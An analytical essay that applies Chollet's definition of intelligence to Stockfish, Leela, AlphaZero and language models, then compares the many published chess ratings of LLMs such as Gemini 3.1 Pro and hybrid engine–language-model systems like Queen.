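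Chollet acknowledges that this seems to conflict with Occam's razor. In one of his examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that was not needed to fit past data.

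The whole formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner to the required skill, so a learner that reaches it half the time receives about half the credit.

With ω and θ set to 1 and success certain, a learner with P = 0.2, E = 0.4 and GD = 0.4 scores 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A slower learner with the same P and GD but E = 1.0 scores 0.33. Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways, since it raises P and leaves less of the solution to count towards GD. A learner that starts with 90% of the solution can have a GD of at most 0.1, so it cannot score above 0.11 even if it needs no experience.

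### Applying the definition to four candidates

The released version of Stockfish is a skill program. It can handle positions that neither it nor its developers have seen, which Chollet calls local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task. But it acquires no new skills, so its intelligence is zero by this definition. A finished Leela network also scores zero, even though it learned chess through training, while engineers wrote Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand. Leela builds a search tree during a game, but the tree only counts as working memory, which Chollet's formalism allows a skill program to have.

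In an example close to AlphaZero, Chollet calls an algorithm that trains networks to play games an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game a skill program. The AlphaZero learning procedure is therefore a learner and can have a positive score, even though the chess player it produced has none.

A language model is harder to classify. If a user describes an invented card game and adds a few sample hands, the model can use them in its reply even though its weights stay fixed. We could treat the model as a learner and the prompt as its experience. We could also treat it as a single large skill program for continuing text, with the prompt as its working memory, in which case it scores zero like the engines. The choice depends on whether the card game is a new task or a new situation within an old one. The definition doesn't settle this, so whoever lists the tasks has to decide.

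The first description seems more reasonable, because the user has given the model a new goal and new rules. Its score then depends mostly on its priors. If the invented game closely resembles whist, the model's weights may already contain nearly all of the solution. If the game resembles nothing in the training text, the same reply should earn a much higher score. This is why Chollet proposed testing systems on puzzles that neither they nor their developers have seen, which led to tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

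### How much practice each learner needs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero at chess for 700,000 steps, each using 4,096 positions. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 games a second, and ran 800 simulations before every move. Training used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, which are neural-network chips, to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. Generating the games on a single first-generation chip would have taken about five years. Shogi took 24 million games and 12 hours, and Go took 21 million games and 34 hours. DeepMind reports that the version it published in 2018 also trained for about nine hours on chess, but for 13 days on Go.

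People need far fewer games. *Estimating the Extent of Unfulfilled Great Potential in Chess* (Howard, 2024) tracked 27,362 players who joined FIDE's rating list between 1985 and 1999. The 822 who became grandmasters had played a median of 472 FIDE-rated games when they won the title, ranging from 30 to 2,291. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that the Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin has played 5,316 rated games since 1985, more than anyone else.

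Rated games are only part of a player's practice. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* (Gee, Seese and colleagues, 2025) counted an average of 8,544 one-minute games per player for 23 grandmasters on Lichess alone. The Decision Science News blog post *A chess computer learned from scratch and surpassed human knowledge* uses a deliberately high estimate of 100 games a day for ten years, or 365,000 games, for a young grandmaster.

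| Learner | Chess games | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, full training | 44 million | Beat Stockfish 8 in a match |
| AlphaZero, first four hours | About 20 million | Overtook Stockfish |
| Young grandmaster, high estimate | 365,000 | Grandmaster title |
| Grandmasters, median | 472 FIDE-rated | Grandmaster title |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaZero. Chollet says we should compare learners at a level of skill they can all reach, and AlphaZero must have passed grandmaster strength some time before it overtook Stockfish. Decision Science News also points out that people receive coaching and strategies that others refined over millions of games, while AlphaZero had to work everything out from the rules. Coaching counts as experience too in Chollet's terms. Still, the gap is more than fifty to one even against the highest human estimate, so people probably do learn more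 from each game.

People also differ in how efficiently they learn. *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* reports that Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet found several players who had spent more than 20,000 hours on chess without reaching master level. A measure based on practice alone would miss this difference, which Chollet's measure is designed to capture.

Language models train on much more material than AlphaZero did. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models, released in 2024. At 300 tokens a game, a written record of AlphaZero's 44 million games would come to about 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as much. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 85,000 years to read Llama 3's text. But a model learns thousands of skills from this text, and only a small part of it concerns any one of them.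 Dividing the total by the number of skills would not give a fair figure either, because what a model learns from one subject often helps with another.

The ranking can change if we measure efficiency in something other than information. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. AlphaZero needed less time to learn chess than any grandmaster, but it uses more computation to choose a move. VentureBeat quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, far fewer than AlphaZero examines in a second.

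The 44 million games AlphaZero played would barely affect its score under Chollet's formula. The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a program's length but not its running time. A very short program can play perfect chess by running a minimax search to the end of the game, although it would never finish in practice. AlphaZero starts with the rules, so it lacks only a few lines of this program. Its P is therefore close to 1 and its GD close to 0, so its score for learning chess is close to 0 whether it needed 44 million games or 44. A time limit on solutions would avoid this result, because a fast program has to contain knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Without such a limit, the formula does not match the informal idea behind it for games with simple rules.

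### Rating the program, the procedure or the designers

If we rate finished programs, both engines score zero, and the language model scores more if learning within the prompt counts. AlphaZero becomes a serious competitor when we rate training procedures instead. Its procedure can learn several board games from their rules, but it needs an exact simulator and a clear final result, so it could not learn translation or medical advice. A language model's training covers those tasks and many others, but it requires far more data. AlphaZero's procedure may therefore rank higher if we only consider board games, while the language model's ranks higher across a broad range of tasks.

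It is also hard to separate what a learning procedure contributes from what its designers contribute. Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this overstated, because the designers built in the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had none of these, and Marcus infers that some of the later programs' strength comes from this built-in structure. His argument relies on the guess that the Atari system would have failed at Go.

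Newer evidence supports him more directly. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program from random weights on eight graphics processors in two and a half days. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 3,251 on a scale based on matches with Stockfish 13. Without search, the same network reached 1,658. The difference comes from the search procedure, which Braun wrote and the program did not learn.

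Braun's program needed only 3.25 million games, about a thirteenth of AlphaZero's total, though the two programs' ratings are not comparable. It may have needed fewer games partly because it learned better and partly because of Braun's decisions. For instance, about half of the training games started from stored positions that still had interesting alternatives to explore. Braun also considered tuning the system on small Go boards, which would have taken less computation, but judged that the settings were unlikely to carry over to chess. The program therefore needs so few games partly because its designer knew what works in chess.

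Chollet's formula treats whatever designers put into a system as priors, which lower its score. This seems right if we want to measure the machine's own intelligence. If we counted the designers as part of the learner, a strong engine would be evidence of great intelligence, but most of that intelligence would be human. Chollet also counts what people inherit through evolution as priors, but he argues that genes can carry only a limited amount of knowledge.

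### Objections and replies

*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) is a dialogue between the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich and an imaginary former student. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it, and the dialogue mentions creativity as something the definition may leave out. He also asked the Turing Award winner Leslie Valiant, who replied that anyone proposing such a model should say which important real-world phenomenon it captures.

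Chollet had already written that his definition is not the "one true" definition and that he wanted it to guide research. That is a fair defence of the definition as a tool, but it leaves room for other senses of "intelligence". Suppose a grandmaster lost all ability to learn but could still find brilliant moves and explain them. Chollet's measure would give this person zero, but most of us would not call them unintelligent. Someone who values good reasoning in its own right can therefore still attribute some intelligence to an engine or a language model with fixed weights.

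Gurevich's technical objection is that Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the choice of reference machine or programming language. Chollet's formula divides one complexity by another, so a constant added to both does not cancel out. If a task's generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and a second language adds a million to both numbers, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which moves the task from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. We could agree on one language, as Gurevich accepts in principle, but no program can even approximate these complexities to within a fixed error. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can still serve as inspiration.

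Chollet admits that fully quantifying priors is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors, can learn the same tasks and can reach the same level of skill, and then asking which needs less experience. For comparisons with people, he suggests starting from the knowledge humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Stockfish and a language model meet none of his three conditions, because Stockfish as shipped cannot learn any task, language models do not reach its level at chess, and nobody can list everything a language model has absorbed from its training text.

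## Matches and puzzles: how well language models play chess

We can compare how well Stockfish and a language model play chess, even though we can't fairly compare how efficiently they learn. Testers have models play full games or ask them for the best move in a single position. We should read the results carefully, because different tests have given the same model ratings more than a thousand points apart.

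### From 2023 to 2025

The first language model known for playing chess well was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. OpenAI designed it to continue a text instead of chatting, so a tester could give it the written record of a game and let it add the next move. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini connected it to chess software and found that it played roughly as well as a skilled human and could beat Carlini himself. GPT-4, which was more capable in most other ways, could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated the rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750, the level of a decent club player.

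Chat models did much worse. In 2024, the independent researcher Maxim Saplin had them play Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and their legal moves, but none won a game. Most of their draws came from reaching the 200-move limit. Stockfish beat the random player in all 1,000 games with a tenth of a millisecond per move, taking 32 moves on average.

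A test from the same year by the search company Kagi gives a very different impression. Kagi set each model the same 1,000 chess puzzles. According to *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them, which Kagi converted to an "adjusted Elo" of 1790. Yet in *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a later version of GPT-4o won only one of 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random, drawing 27 and losing two. A model only has to find one short sequence of good moves to solve a puzzle, but to win a game it has to avoid disasters for dozens of moves and then force checkmate. The 1790 figure therefore reflects GPT-4o's ability to solve puzzles and should not be read as its playing strength.

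Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models this way. On each turn, a model could request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used ten exchanges without moving. Only reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, scored above 50%. On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games, compared with 0.7% for the other models. The other models lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the rules of the conversation and only 2.8% by checkmate, so the test mostly measured whether these models could follow instructions for a whole game.

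A few of the best models then played against Dragon, an engine with 25 strength settings. The weakest setting corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further setting adds about 125. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, scored a rating of 758, which is slightly above the average Chess.com player's and far below a master's.

A few months earlier, in August 2025, the same model, o3, had won the first chess event on Game Arena, a platform run by the Google-owned site Kaggle. It went unbeaten and defeated xAI's Grok 4 in the final (BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*). By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped Game Arena's rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Liu, He and colleagues ran a larger competition of this kind in *ChessArena*, with 13 models and more than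 800 games. Such contests show which language model is best, but measuring how well it plays requires some opponents of known strength.

### Ratings in 2026

Saplin's leaderboard for the *LLM Chess* test provides such opponents. It bases its ratings on games against Dragon and against a random player whose own rating comes from playing Dragon. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took first place with 1532, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1511 (Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*). GPT-5.5's rating is about 770 points above the earlier figure for o3. The two ratings were calculated differently, but a gap that large almost certainly reflects real progress, because it means GPT-5.5 would be expected to score about 99% against o3.

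ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2* covers models from the second half of 2026. Glicko-2 is related to the Elo system but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The site uses games against engines to calibrate its scale to Lichess's ratings for slow games.

| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
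| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 2101 | 1627–2574 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |

The order of the models in this table means very little. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only one game, and its rating interval runs from ordinary club level to grandmaster level. The two models with about 60 games each are 41 points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these games don't show that it plays better chess.

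### One model, six ratings

At least six groups or sites have measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's chess, which makes it useful for comparing the tests. Its lowest rating comes from ChessBench, which is unrelated to ChessBenchLLM despite the similar name. ChessBench is a site by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, according to a post on a York University website (jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*). The post links to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the site's results written by Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The summary gives ratings of 1149 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1119 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 was not among the five highest-rated models. Since a language model wrote the summary, its figures are second-hand and its interpretation needs checking.

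At the high end, Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna at 1822. Each model played four games against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865 on a scale tied to Lichess. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with Stockfish limited to a 2200 rating, but the model only had to choose among four moves that an engine had listed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating on the AI Chess Leaderboard falls between these extremes, at 1869 in April 2026 according to Doroshenko.

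| Test | Result for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scale | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench | 1149 | Its own | Illegal moves can lose the game |
| LLM Chess leaderboard | 1511 | Chess.com, by way of Dragon | Model can request the legal moves |
| AI Chess Leaderboard | 1869 | Its own | "Reasoning" mode |
| ChessBenchLLM | 2037 | Lichess, slow games | Medium effort, one retry after an illegal move |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 2201 | Lichess, fast games | High effort, 32 games |
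| Le Mercier and colleagues | Level with Stockfish at 2200 | Stockfish's strength setting | Chooses from four listed moves, 20 games |

A player rated 1149 would expect to score about one point in 400 games against a player rated 2201 from the same pool. Both ratings belong to the same model, so much of the difference must come from the tests.

### Scales and forfeits

Some of the gap comes from differences between the rating scales. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess, and the median FIDE Master 2470. Players need FIDE ratings of 2500 and 2300 to earn these titles, so Lichess ratings seem to be roughly 200 points higher at this level. The difference may not be the same for weaker players. But if it is, and if ChessBench's scale is close to FIDE's, it explains only about a fifth of the gap between 1149 and 2201.

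Illegal moves probably matter more. ChessBench reports a "coherence" score, which is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence is 0.81. Neither share can be above 1, so at most 19% of its games had an illegal move.

In ChessBenchLLM, 99.5% of the same model's moves were legal, which is consistent with the previous figure. If each move has a 0.5% chance of being illegal, about 18% of 40-move games will include at least one illegal move.

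Under ChessBenchLLM's rules, a model that makes an illegal move is told so and gets another try, and only a second illegal move loses the game. With the same error rate, fewer than 2% of 40-move games would contain two illegal moves. This assumes that errors are independent. The true share is probably higher, because a model that has lost track of the board is likely to go wrong again. Even so, a model playing the same way might forfeit nearly a fifth of its games if the first illegal move lost the game, but very few under ChessBenchLLM's rules.

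How much forfeits lower a rating depends on the opponents. A model that would score 50% against equal opponents scores 40.5% if it forfeits 19% of its games, which lowers its rating by only about 70 points. Against much weaker opponents, the loss can be much larger. A model with the same forfeit rate that wins all its other games scores 81%, and the Elo formula puts it 252 points above its opponents, however well it plays. If those opponents averaged 900, its rating could not go much above 1150. Forfeits could therefore explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's ChessBench rating almost entirely if it mostly played weak opponents there, but hardly at all if it played opponents near its own strength.

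It's debatable whether a language model's chess rating should include games it forfeits by making illegal moves. A person who made an illegal move in every fifth game would not be a strong player in any tournament, and a user who wants a reliable opponent has good reason to count these forfeits. But someone who wants to know how well a model chooses between legal moves should count them separately. A single rating combines how often a model makes illegal moves with how well it chooses legal ones, so two models with the same rating might need very different improvements.

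### Listed moves and other help

A harness can prevent most illegal moves by listing the legal ones. According to the ChessBench summary, doing this raised the share of legal moves from 8% to 73% for one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. This is some evidence that language models do not keep an adequate internal model of the board, but not the strong evidence that the summary takes it to be. Even with the list, the model failed to give a legal move 27% of the time, and copying a move from a list doesn't require any knowledge of the board. Some of the failures were therefore probably about following instructions or formatting. A model may also keep good track of the pieces and still make mistakes in working out the legal moves, as the summary partly concedes.

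Kolasani and colleagues tested the effect of the harness more systematically by changing one feature of their setup at a time. Two models played 30 games against the random player in each version. A score of 50% means equal numbers of wins and losses.

| Version | o4-mini, low effort | Grok 3 Mini, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board written in Forsyth–Edwards Notation | 95.0% | 63.3% |
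| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| No list of legal moves available | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Previous moves included | 76.7% | 75.0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most when the harness put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move. Its score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, a gain of about 400 Elo points against a fixed opponent. That estimate is rough, because one or two games can change it a lot when the score is so close to 100%. The harness made no chess decisions for the model, so much of the model's poor score in the standard setup was due to the way it had to communicate.

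Removing the list of legal moves hurt Grok 3 Mini badly, while o4-mini did slightly better without it. o4-mini's improvement may be chance, since 30 games are too few to establish a difference of 13 percentage points. Still, the contrast between the two models shows that we can't add a fixed number of points to a rating for each kind of help.

Le Mercier and colleagues gave the model much more help than a list of legal moves. On each turn, Stockfish supplied four candidates: its best move, a decent one, a mediocre one and a bad one. The model was not told which was which. Guessing at random would find Stockfish's best move a quarter of the time, whereas a player normally has to find it among about 30 legal moves. The harness also ruled out illegal moves and many of the worst blunders.

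With this help, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro finished level with its opponent, as the median final position across 20 games was worth zero centipawns. The result measures the model's ability to judge moves and doesn't show that it plays at 2200 without the list. The 2200 is also a limit in Stockfish's settings, not a Lichess rating, so its closeness to Bhaskar and colleagues' 2201 is a coincidence.

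The same experiment shows that these results are sensitive to the prompt. When four copies of the model discussed the candidates and voted, they finished with a median advantage of 198 centipawns, or about two pawns. Le Mercier and colleagues then warned the copies that one of them might be an imposter, although none was. The copies accused one another, some accused themselves, and the median advantage fell to 46.5 centipawns.

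### Reasoning effort and running out of tokens

Developers let users choose how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against the random player, raising this setting from low to high improved scores by up to 20 percentage points. Running several copies of o4-mini and combining their suggestions helped less.

Even recent models can play very badly without reasoning. In ChessBenchLLM's log for December 2, 2025, a run of games ended in forfeits after 2 to 14 moves, nearly all by models with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort, while ChessBenchLLM tested it at medium, which may explain part of the difference between its ratings of 2201 and 2037.

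Reasoning costs money, so a language model's budget can decide a game. Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy* reports two games that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 played with $15 worth of tokens each. GPT-5.5 won the first in 39 moves but used at least one and a half times as many tokens as its opponent. It ran out partway through the second game, and lost after the harness began playing random moves for it. The official score was 1–1, but only the first game was between two language models throughout.

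### How many games are enough

A game against a strong reasoning model can be expensive. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 for a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol, which is why they stopped at 32 per model. Kolasani and colleagues give a formula for how uncertain a rating is after a given number of games:

standard error = 1 / √( Σ E(1 − E) · (ln 10 / 400)² )

E is the expected score in each game, and the sum is over all games. E(1 − E) is greatest when E is 0.5 and close to zero when one side is almost sure to win, so games between well-matched players give the most information.

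A player rated 2201 should score about 10 points in 32 games against Bhaskar and colleagues' eight engines. The player would score under 10% against each of the four strongest engines, so half of the games provide little information about its rating. The standard error is about 89 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2026 to 2376. One extra win would have raised the rating by about 45 points.

This interval overlaps with ChessBenchLLM's 1923 to 2152, so the two results do not contradict each other. Given this interval, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 130-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol could also easily be luck. The real uncertainty may be larger, because Bhaskar and colleagues started every game from one of two openings. Language models can repeat themselves from the same start, and repeated games provide less information than new ones. The first ten moves of Sereda's two games, for instance, were identical.

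Judging by all six results, Gemini 3.1 Pro most likely plays like a strong club player when the harness shows it the position clearly, lets it reason at length and allows an occasional illegal move. Its 1149 rating on ChessBench would then reflect much stricter conditions. However, LLM Chess also gave it a relatively low rating even though it could ask for the legal moves there, so forfeits probably don't fully explain the low ratings.

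### Puzzles that no model has seen

Testing single positions avoids some of these problems. It takes little computation, and one bad move doesn't affect the next position. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses 100 such positions. Epoch generated new puzzles because a model may have seen published ones in training.

Its program starts each game with six random moves by each side, which quickly leads to positions nobody has played before. Stockfish then plays on at a random strength. When the game is over, Stockfish at full strength looks for positions with one best move that the weaker version missed. The program throws out positions where the best move captures an undefended piece, or uses a less valuable piece to capture a more valuable one, because those are usually too obvious. About one game in five yields a puzzle.

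The model receives the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation and can write up to a million tokens before submitting a move. It gets credit only for the move that Stockfish prefers. When Epoch introduced the test in December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%.

Epoch also gave five human players 20 puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
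| 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

The two best players scored about twice as high as the best model at the time, and even the weakest of the five matched it. The humans' puzzles may also have been harder than the full set, as the average AI score was 5.4 percentage points lower on them. But the human scores are rough. With only 20 puzzles, a player who scored 75% might have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 90%, and the player rated 2035 did better than the one rated 2265.

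Epoch AI released a second version of the test in October 2026, after outside auditors found that some Claude models often used up all their tokens without submitting a move. The new harness prompts a model to continue if it is cut off, and requires an immediate answer if it uses up its whole budget. Epoch re-ran every model it could and got scores broadly similar to the first version's, so the flaw doesn't seem to have distorted the overall results much.

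Epoch's test is deliberately hard, which helps explain why these scores are low despite the high ratings in Bhaskar and colleagues' matches. It includes only positions that one version of Stockfish got wrong, and it gives no credit for the second-best move. Bhaskar and colleagues used a milder standard on 1,000 positions from ordinary human games, counting a move as a mistake only if it reduced the player's expected win rate by at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice avoided a mistake in 89.0% of these positions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's in 86.8%. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the figures were 82.5% and 81.9%.

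An 11% mistake rate means four or five mistakes in a 40-move game. A club player may not punish them all, but a strong engine will punish nearly every one. This helps explain why a model that chooses acceptable moves almost all the time can still have no chance against Stockfish.

### The distance to Stockfish

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201 and Stockfish's rating on a CCRL list come from separate pools, so subtracting one from the other would not give the gap in playing strength. The error could be several hundred points, since ratings for even the same language model differ by that much.

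Bhaskar and colleagues' matches offer a better comparison, because some of the opponents were weakened versions of Stockfish. They limited how many positions, or nodes, Stockfish could search before each move:

| Positions searched per move | Stockfish's rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1978 |
| 100 | 2085 |
| 1,000 | 2597 |
| 3,000 | 2838 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2201 falls between the second and third rows. If the rating rises steadily between them with each doubling of the search, the model plays about as well as Stockfish searching 170 positions. The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero in 2017 searched 70 million positions a second, so it would have searched 170 in about two millionths of a second.

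Even with a tiny search of 3,000 positions per move, Stockfish is rated 637 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Elo formula predicts that the language model would score about one point in 40 games against it. Leela's network is further ahead, even without search. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) rates the network at 2987 on the same scale, so Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score one point in more than 90 games against it.

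Full-strength Stockfish is certainly well above both of these, but no match has measured by how much. Increasing the search from 100 to 1,000 positions added 512 points, and going from 1,000 to 3,000 added another 241. A normal search is many thousands of times larger than 3,000 positions. We can't extend the trend that far, because strong engines draw many of their games with each other, so each further increase in search probably adds fewer points. Even so, a gap of more than 1,000 points seems very likely.

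A direct match between Stockfish and a language model would not measure the gap between them, because Stockfish would win every game. A tester would need a series of matches between players close enough in strength for both to score points. The language model would play a version of Stockfish limited to a few hundred positions per move, that version would play one allowed a few times as many, and so on up to full strength. The sum of the Elo differences would then estimate the total gap, assuming that such differences add up reliably over a long chain of matches.

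## Language models joined to chess engines

A language model could close most of that gap at once with the help of an engine. The comparison would then depend on what we count as part of the language model. In some combinations an engine's network is built into the model, and in others the model calls a separate engine.

### Queen

Queen, which Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University introduced in October 2026, plays chess and explains its moves in English. A Leela network with 240 million parameters processes the board, and SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training, generates the text. Sixteen added cross-attention layers connect the two. For each token the language model produces, these layers compare its state with Leela's internal description of each of the 64 squares. They then add a mixture of the descriptions to that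 state, giving more weight to the more relevant squares.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these layers on computer-generated questions, leaving Leela and SmolLM3 unchanged. The early questions were about where the pieces stood, and later ones were about legal moves, captures and checks. The hardest were about the position after up to eight moves, and the model answered 96% of these correctly. It then learned to write explanations from 8,602 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, and afterwards had a rating of 1782.

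Seven rounds of search and distillation followed. In each round, the model named three promising moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. A second language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of why the best move was better than the others. Training on these explanations taught the first model to reach similar conclusions without looking ahead. AlphaZero's network learned from its own search in much the same way, but from move probabilities instead of written explanations. The first language model's ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697.

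Unlike AlphaZero, Queen was also trained with help from Stockfish. If all three of the model's moves were mistakes, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the worst of them with Stockfish's best move. They also used Stockfish to discard explanations whose main line did not improve on the old one. During a game, however, Queen uses neither Stockfish nor a search program.

Queen's final rating comes from 32 games. Kolasani and colleagues' formula gives it a standard error of about 83 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2535 to 2860. This is consistent with the claim that Queen plays like a typical grandmaster, whose Lichess rating is 2730. Chance could easily explain the drop in the fifth round, but not Queen's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Novaknown objects that this comparison is between a chatbot that contains an engine's network and chatbots that do not.

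Novaknown rates the Leela network alone at 2987. Queen, which uses that network to read the board, would be expected to score only about 16 points in 100 games against it. Joining the network to a language model therefore produced a weaker player, though one that can explain its moves.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen just copies Leela's move and invents a reason for it. They chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as Stockfish's best. Queen chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8% of them, so it does not always copy. But a player choosing at random among five or more good moves would match Leela's choice at most 20% of the time, while Queen matched it 46.2% of the time. A model that read Leela's preferences imperfectly could produce this result without any chess judgement of its own. Positions where Leela is wrong and Queen is right would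 be better evidence of such judgement.

The language model mainly contributes the explanations, which are less impressive than the moves. On a five-point scale for the correct use of chess concepts, Queen scored 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and GPT-5.6-Sol 3.61. Novaknown points out that GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge, but this doesn't explain why Gemini also scored higher than Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that when Queen makes up a tactical idea in one round, the combined explanation can carry it into the next.

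### What happens without Leela

Bhaskar and colleagues removed one part at a time to find out how much each matters. Repeating all seven rounds would have been expensive, so they ran these tests on the early version that had learned only from GPT-5.6-Sol's examples. The version without Leela received a written list of the pieces and their squares instead.

| Early version of Queen | Rating | Tactical puzzles where the first move was not a mistake |
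|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the Leela network | 514 (lost all 32 games) | 9.7% |
| With Leela, but without the training on board questions | 514 (lost all 32 games) | 1.3% |

The 514 rating is a floor given to any model that lost every game. By the Elo formula, even a player rated 1400 would have about a 70% chance of losing all 32 games against these opponents, ignoring draws. Three models that clearly differ in ability all received 514. One of them, C1-4B, a chess-trained language model from another group, still avoided a mistake on 43.2% of the puzzles.

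Novaknown subtracts 514 from 2697 and concludes that removing the engine makes Queen 2,183 points weaker. This treats 514, which is only a floor, as a measurement. The two figures also come from different versions of the model, 514 from an early one and 2697 from the final one. The experiment does show that the early version needed Leela to play well at all.

The language model needed its training on the board questions as much as it needed Leela. Without that training, it could not use what Leela had computed. If we credited each part with all the playing strength lost by removing it, Leela and the training would each get credit for nearly all of the strength. Removing parts can show which ones are necessary, but not how to divide the credit between them.

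GPT-5.6-Sol's examples were easier to replace. Bhaskar and colleagues trained another version on template-written explanations based on Stockfish's old handwritten scoring formula. It started at 2115, compared with 1782 for the version trained on GPT-5.6-Sol's examples, and was still ahead three rounds later, at 2497 to 2346.

### Giving a model the engine's answers or its internal state

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the type of connection matters by giving one 14-billion-parameter language model different kinds of access to Leela. In some versions, Leela was a tool that returned a short text listing its top moves with their probabilities and values. In another, the model also received 32 tokens computed from Leela's internal state.

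The tasks required more than finding good moves. In one, the model predicted the move that a human of a given rating had played. In others, it ranked puzzles by how interesting Lichess users found them or wrote commentary on a whole game.

| Access to Leela | Human moves predicted | Puzzle interest (rank correlation) | Commentary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained on the tasks | 34% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
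| Text, not trained on the tasks | 39% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Text, trained on the tasks | 45% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Text and internal state, trained on the tasks | 53% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The two versions that received only text had the same engine, but the trained one scored far higher on commentary, so using an engine well is a separate skill. Adding Leela's internal state improved results on all three tasks, and most on puzzle interest. When Harini and colleagues filled the 32 extra tokens with the output of a different board-reading network, most of the benefit disappeared, so most of the gain came from what Leela had computed.

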